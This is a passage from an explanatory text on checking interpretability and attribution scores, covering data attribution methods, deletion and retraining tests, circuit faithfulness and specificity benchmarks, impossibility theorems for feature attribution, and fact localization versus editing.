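This accuracy takes a lot of computation when there are many test inputs, because each one needs its own backward pass through training, which takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their computation hardly grows with the number of images, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

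Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of any data used in those steps.

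### The size of the change and the curvature in between

If the curvature is roughly constant, the error of the first-order approximation is about half the curvature times the square of the change. Halving the change therefore cuts the error to a quarter and the relative error to about half. This fits MAGIC's results, which are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is missing and get worse as the share approaches 20%. Similarly, in the two-update example, MAGIC predicts each single removal exactly, but for removing both examples it predicts a fall of 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, and the true fall is 1.75.

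Investigators can often keep the change small when they remove training data, since removing one example in 50,000 barely alters the average loss. They have less control with activation patching, because the two prompts determine the distance between the activations. More similar prompts would reduce that distance, but they can hide part of the mechanism, as they did for the heads that detect a repeated name.

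Curvature at the starting point isn't enough to judge whether a gradient estimate is reliable. For min(1, a), the first and second derivatives are both zero at a = 2, so the estimate is 0 even with a second-order correction. Dividing the path into five steps gives −0.8, because two of the five gradients come from the sloping part. An investigator who sees a score of zero can't tell from the gradient alone whether the component does nothing or the output is merely flat near the component's current value. Exact patches on a random sample of the low-scoring components would show how often the second explanation is right.

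## How can scores be checked, and what do they entitle one to conclude?

Comparing a gradient estimate with an exact perturbation can show whether the estimate is accurate, but not whether the score identifies what the model relies on. For an ordinary model, nobody has a list of right answers to compare the scores with. The held-out prediction test doesn't need one, because it checks predictions for new subsets. Researchers have devised several other checks, each with a weakness.

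### Deleting features in order of their scores

A common check on scores for input features uses two curves that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced with RISE in 2018. For the deletion curve, the investigator removes features one at a time, highest score first, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a low average height is better. For the insertion curve, she starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, and a high average is better.

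The table applies both curves to the earlier three-element example, in which A or B supplies 6 and C supplies 2.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average height | Outputs during insertion | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 4.7 | 0, 6, 6, 8 | 5.3 |
| C, A, B | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 5.3 | 0, 2, 8, 8 | 4.7 |
| A, C, B | 8, 8, 6, 0 | 6.0 | 0, 6, 8, 8 | 6.0 |

The ranking A, C, B has the best insertion curve and the worst deletion curve. When two features can substitute for each other, removing both early makes the output fall fastest, but restoring only one early makes it rise fastest. So neither curve can show which ranking is right.

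The check is also partly circular, because investigators often remove features the same way for the test as for the scores. Suppose black squares push a classifier towards "crossword puzzle", as in the earlier examples of missingness bias. Occlusion with black squares then gives high scores to the patches whose blackening has this effect, and a deletion curve made the same way falls steeply, but both results could come from the squares themselves.

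Occlusion scores have a guaranteed advantage at the first step, because the top-ranked feature is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most. In the table, the leave-one-out ranking (C first) is ahead after one deletion, with an output of 6 compared with 8, but behind after two. Testing with a different replacement, such as a blur, makes the check less circular, although the model may also react oddly to the blur.

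### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2018 to deal with off-distribution inputs. The investigator removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new model was trained on such images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

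But ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, which depends on the other inputs in the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the earlier model f(x1, x2) = x1. The scores correctly give all the credit to x1. If the investigator removes x1 and retrains, the new model learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so x1 looks unimportant under ROAR. That conclusion is reasonable about the data, because x2 carries the same information, but wrong about the original model, which uses only x1.

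The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. If a method accurately outlines the dog in every photograph of a dog, the retrained model can recognise the dog-shaped hole, and the method would then score badly because its outlines were accurate.

Removing training examples and retraining doesn't have the first problem, because the effect of retraining without an example is often what the investigator wants to know.

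### Planting the answer

Scores can also be checked on a model built so that the correct attributions are known. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it to the model. One task introduced new functions that each return one fixed value, and the other introduced arbitrary rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. The test questions used wording that didn't appear in the training documents.

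Earlier benchmarks differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell why a method did well on one and badly on another. Yu and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time: the number of documents that state each fact (N), the number of facts, or the presence of distractors, which are documents that imitate the question's wording but concern a different function. For each question, they measured recall, the share of the N correct documents that a method ranked in its top N, and averaged it over three training runs.

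On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the rules task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts mattered less. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, did well on both tasks.

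Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is that standard methods average over every token in a document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The other is the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient is

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

A token the model has learned well therefore contributes little. If p is 0.99 for the token that states the fact and 0.2 for an irrelevant one, the factor (1 − p) is 0.01 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Using the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), removes this factor.

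The researchers tried both remedies on a method that just multiplies gradients together, using 50 documents per fact, plus distractors. Recall was 0.01 with neither remedy. It rose to 0.30 when they counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, to 0.35 when they changed only the loss, and to 1.00 when they did both.

Most of these methods estimate the effect of leaving out a single document, which is not quite what recall measures. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should hardly affect the answer, so each one's true leave-one-out effect is close to zero. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from this redundancy rather than from poor approximation. BM25's success is also partly due to the design, because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents.

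A retraining test on real facts helps with both concerns. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, retrained the model and measured the drop in its factual accuracy. At the largest number of removals, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the original loss and by 40% when it used the log-odds. Choosing the top ten tokens made a difference of at most six points on this benchmark, so the effect of that remedy seems to depend more on the benchmark.

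### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Researchers usually judge a circuit by two tests. It is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when they ablate everything else, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. Faithfulness turns the first test into a number. In the notation used so far, the version in *MIB* is

faithfulness = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(all) − v(∅)],

where C is the circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model.

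In the three-element example, the circuit {A, C} has an output of 8 and a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it still leaves an output of 6 because B takes over. The circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and the faithfulness score does not show that B exists.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one kind of ambiguous sentence in a small model. A score that high is no better than a low one for explaining how the model behaves.

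### How the ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections;
- the replacement value;
- the positions in the text to ablate;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
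- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole components and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In the retest, ablating connections instead of components gave much higher percentages, while resampling instead of mean ablation and ablating at every position in the text each gave lower ones. Some combinations of these choices gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. The original hypothesis was about particular connections at particular positions, and the test that matched it most closely gave a median well above 100%.

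A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher figures, and that a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

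Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation, because the choice helps to define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so that its workings were known. The program calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are x's. One connection in the model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

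Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods on this model and another like it. The methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but the answer key was based on zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. Miller and colleagues based the answer key on resampling instead. One method already ablated single connections rather than whole components, and they changed the other two to do the same. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly.

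### A common benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. It supplies the matched prompts, uses them for every ablation, and keeps a private test set. The tasks involve choosing names, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

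The benchmark also tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the results with two measures. The average faithfulness across sizes rewards finding components that help with the task. The average distance between faithfulness and 1 rewards finding any component with a strong effect, including those that hurt. Random circuits had an average distance of about 0.7, and the best methods were below 0.1 for most tasks.

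EAP-IG did best overall, and patching every connection exactly did not always beat it. On the name task, exact patching had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

*MIB* includes one model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, so one can see how much a method gains from using the same ablation as the test. The table compares versions of edge attribution patching that differ only in the ablation they use to find the circuit. The recovery score is an AUROC, so guessing scores about 0.5.

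| Ablation used to find the circuit | Distance from full model, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Using matched prompts gives far better scores on the faithfulness test, which also uses matched prompts, but it has no advantage in finding the planted circuit. The two columns come from different models, and the differences in the second are small. Still, the large gap in the first column is probably largely due to the method and the test both using matched prompts, an effect *MIB* acknowledges would be expected.

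*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency without being specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani examined this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing names, questions about colours, easy science questions and hard science questions.

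For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They then calculated consistency, which is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They also calculated the specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost on a task when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks.

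They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) to find circuits. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

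Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons in one example's circuit didn't recur in other examples. The main tests used zero ablation, which can damage a model regardless of what the ablated component does, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

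This is because the larger circuits share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent most of its attention to a marker at the start of the text, which suggests that its role is not specific to one task. Such components may be essential to the name task only because the model needs them for any task. Li and Subramani note that reusable parts might help the model to generalise. However, because the parts are shared, one can learn little from the circuit about how the model chooses a name.

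Addition and Boolean logic were exceptions. For addition, ablating only the components that another task's circuit didn't share removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For Boolean logic, the same components recurred consistently, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set.

The two discovery methods also found largely different circuits for the same task. The circuits had a Jaccard index (the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one) of 0.23. For two circuits of 20 components each, that means seven or eight in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks were more alike, with an index of 0.56, or about 14 in common. Differences between published circuits may therefore reflect the discovery methods more than the tasks.

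### Does a circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that shows how a model reaches its answers should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Average scores hardly test this when mistakes are rare. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that was always right would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

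The researchers therefore measured agreement separately for right and wrong answers. With mean ablation, the name circuit found by hand and three found automatically gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

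Part of the gap could arise because the model tends to choose its wrong answers by narrow margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. This eliminated the gap for one set of hard science questions. A small circuit in Llama-3.1 gave the same answer as the model on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong, but on only 46.7% of those it got right by similarly narrow margins. The gap remained on the name task, however.

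They then looked for what the name circuit was missing. Restoring 63 selected head-and-position combinations raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same size, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3%.

The restored heads also helped to explain the errors. In one mechanism, the object being given (a bone, for example) affects the heads that normally turn attention away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced what those restored heads read from the object with information about a snack, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They could not have found the object's effect by studying the original circuit alone.

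Reproducing errors is still not proof of the right mechanism. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

### What feature scores can't tell you about small changes

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant's income a high positive SHAP score. She might conclude that a slightly higher income would improve her chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the score doesn't support this conclusion without further assumptions. Their theorem has four main conditions:

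- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole dataset.
- The method is linear in their sense. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that the investigator is asking about.
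- The class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any specified way inside that range and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

We can see why the theorem holds from a model f with one feature, t. The input is t = 1 and the baseline is t = 0, so by completeness the score must be f(1) − f(0).

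| Output as t goes from 0 to 1 | Score | Effect of raising t slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at t = ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at t = ½, then stays level | 1 | No change |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at t = ½, then rises to 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Each model's output continues past 1 in the direction it was already going. The first three models have the same score but respond differently to a small increase in the feature, and the last has a score of zero but is sensitive to the feature. A leave-one-out score with the same baseline would be identical here, so it can mislead in the same way. With more features, linearity lets us prove the result one feature at a time.

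The theorem covers every test that uses only the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a rising model that the test can guarantee for all such models, and specificity is the corresponding guarantee for falling models. They satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test that guarantees 90% sensitivity can therefore guarantee at most 10% specificity, which is no better than ignoring the score and answering "rising" 90% of the time.

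This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied each feature by up to 10% of its range to find the true local behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. All the methods were close to guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

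*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which ordinary scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The SHAP score still correctly divides up the difference between this output and the baseline output, but using it to answer a question about a small change is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the investigator should first define the task and then test it directly. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher income would help, she can raise the income slightly and run the model again.

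They also prove that if the output can't change faster than some known rate, enough random trials will almost certainly detect any effect above a chosen size, with no false alarms. Without that limit, any number of trials could miss a narrow spike in the output. Direct testing takes many runs when many features change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output with a probability above 90%.

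### Where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find middle layers that seem to recall facts, then changed facts by editing one of those layers. The edits' success seemed to support the locations that tracing had found. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing facts at different layers and comparing each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The tracing effect was almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit. Editing a layer far from where tracing had located a fact could often replace that fact.

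Both results can be correct because the interventions differ. Tracing restores an activation in a corrupted run and measures whether the old answer returns, while editing changes a weight so that the model gives a new answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a layer that plays no part in recalling a fact can still be edited to override it. Suppose tracing correctly identifies layer 15 as adding 3 to the logit for "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle. An edit that makes layer 5 add 5 to the logit for "Paris" on the same prompts would change the answer, even if layer 15 still added 3 for "Seattle".

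Hase and colleagues also tried several variants of editing. Tracing was related to success in one of them, in which the edit had to make the model give the original answer despite a noisy subject. This fits the explanation above, because that variant resembles tracing most closely. Even there, the choice of layer to edit predicted success much better than tracing did.

So a successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the layer already stored the fact. Li and Subramani point out that editing a component shared by many tasks could also disturb the other tasks.

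### Which conclusions a score supports

A leave-one-out score supports only the claim that, on a given input, replacing a particular element with a particular value changed a particular output by the measured amount. If the output or the training is random, even that claim needs repeated runs. A Shapley or Banzhaf value supports a similar claim about an average over specified subsets. Claims broader than these need further experiments.

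| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The element matters whatever replaces it | Scores with several replacement values |
| An element with a score near zero is irrelevant | Removing it in other contexts, including together with possible backups |
| A small increase in the feature would raise the output | Running the model with that increase |
| The circuit is specific to this task | The damage it does to other tasks, and the damage other circuits do to this one |
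| The circuit explains the model's answers | Agreement on individual prompts, including the model's errors |
| Editing this layer will change a fact | Making the edit and checking other behaviour |
| The feature matters in other models trained on the same data | Scores from retrained models |

The choice of replacement value can even reverse the direction of an effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a case in which switching the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' scores. The paper doesn't treat this as a failure, because each baseline is used to answer a different question, but the investigator has to report which one she used.

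A zero score from averaging also doesn't prove that there was no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured result. But a requirement could add 2 in half of the orders in which requirements can be added and subtract 2 in the other half, which would give it a Shapley value of zero.

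Scores can also change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features that play symmetrical roles in the data. For any model that relies more on the first, there is an equally accurate one that relies more on the second. In the paper's simulations, the ranking of the two features reversed in about half of the comparisons between models. Changing from independent to conditional draws didn't make the ranking more stable. A ranking can therefore be accurate for one model but no more reliable than chance as a description of the data.
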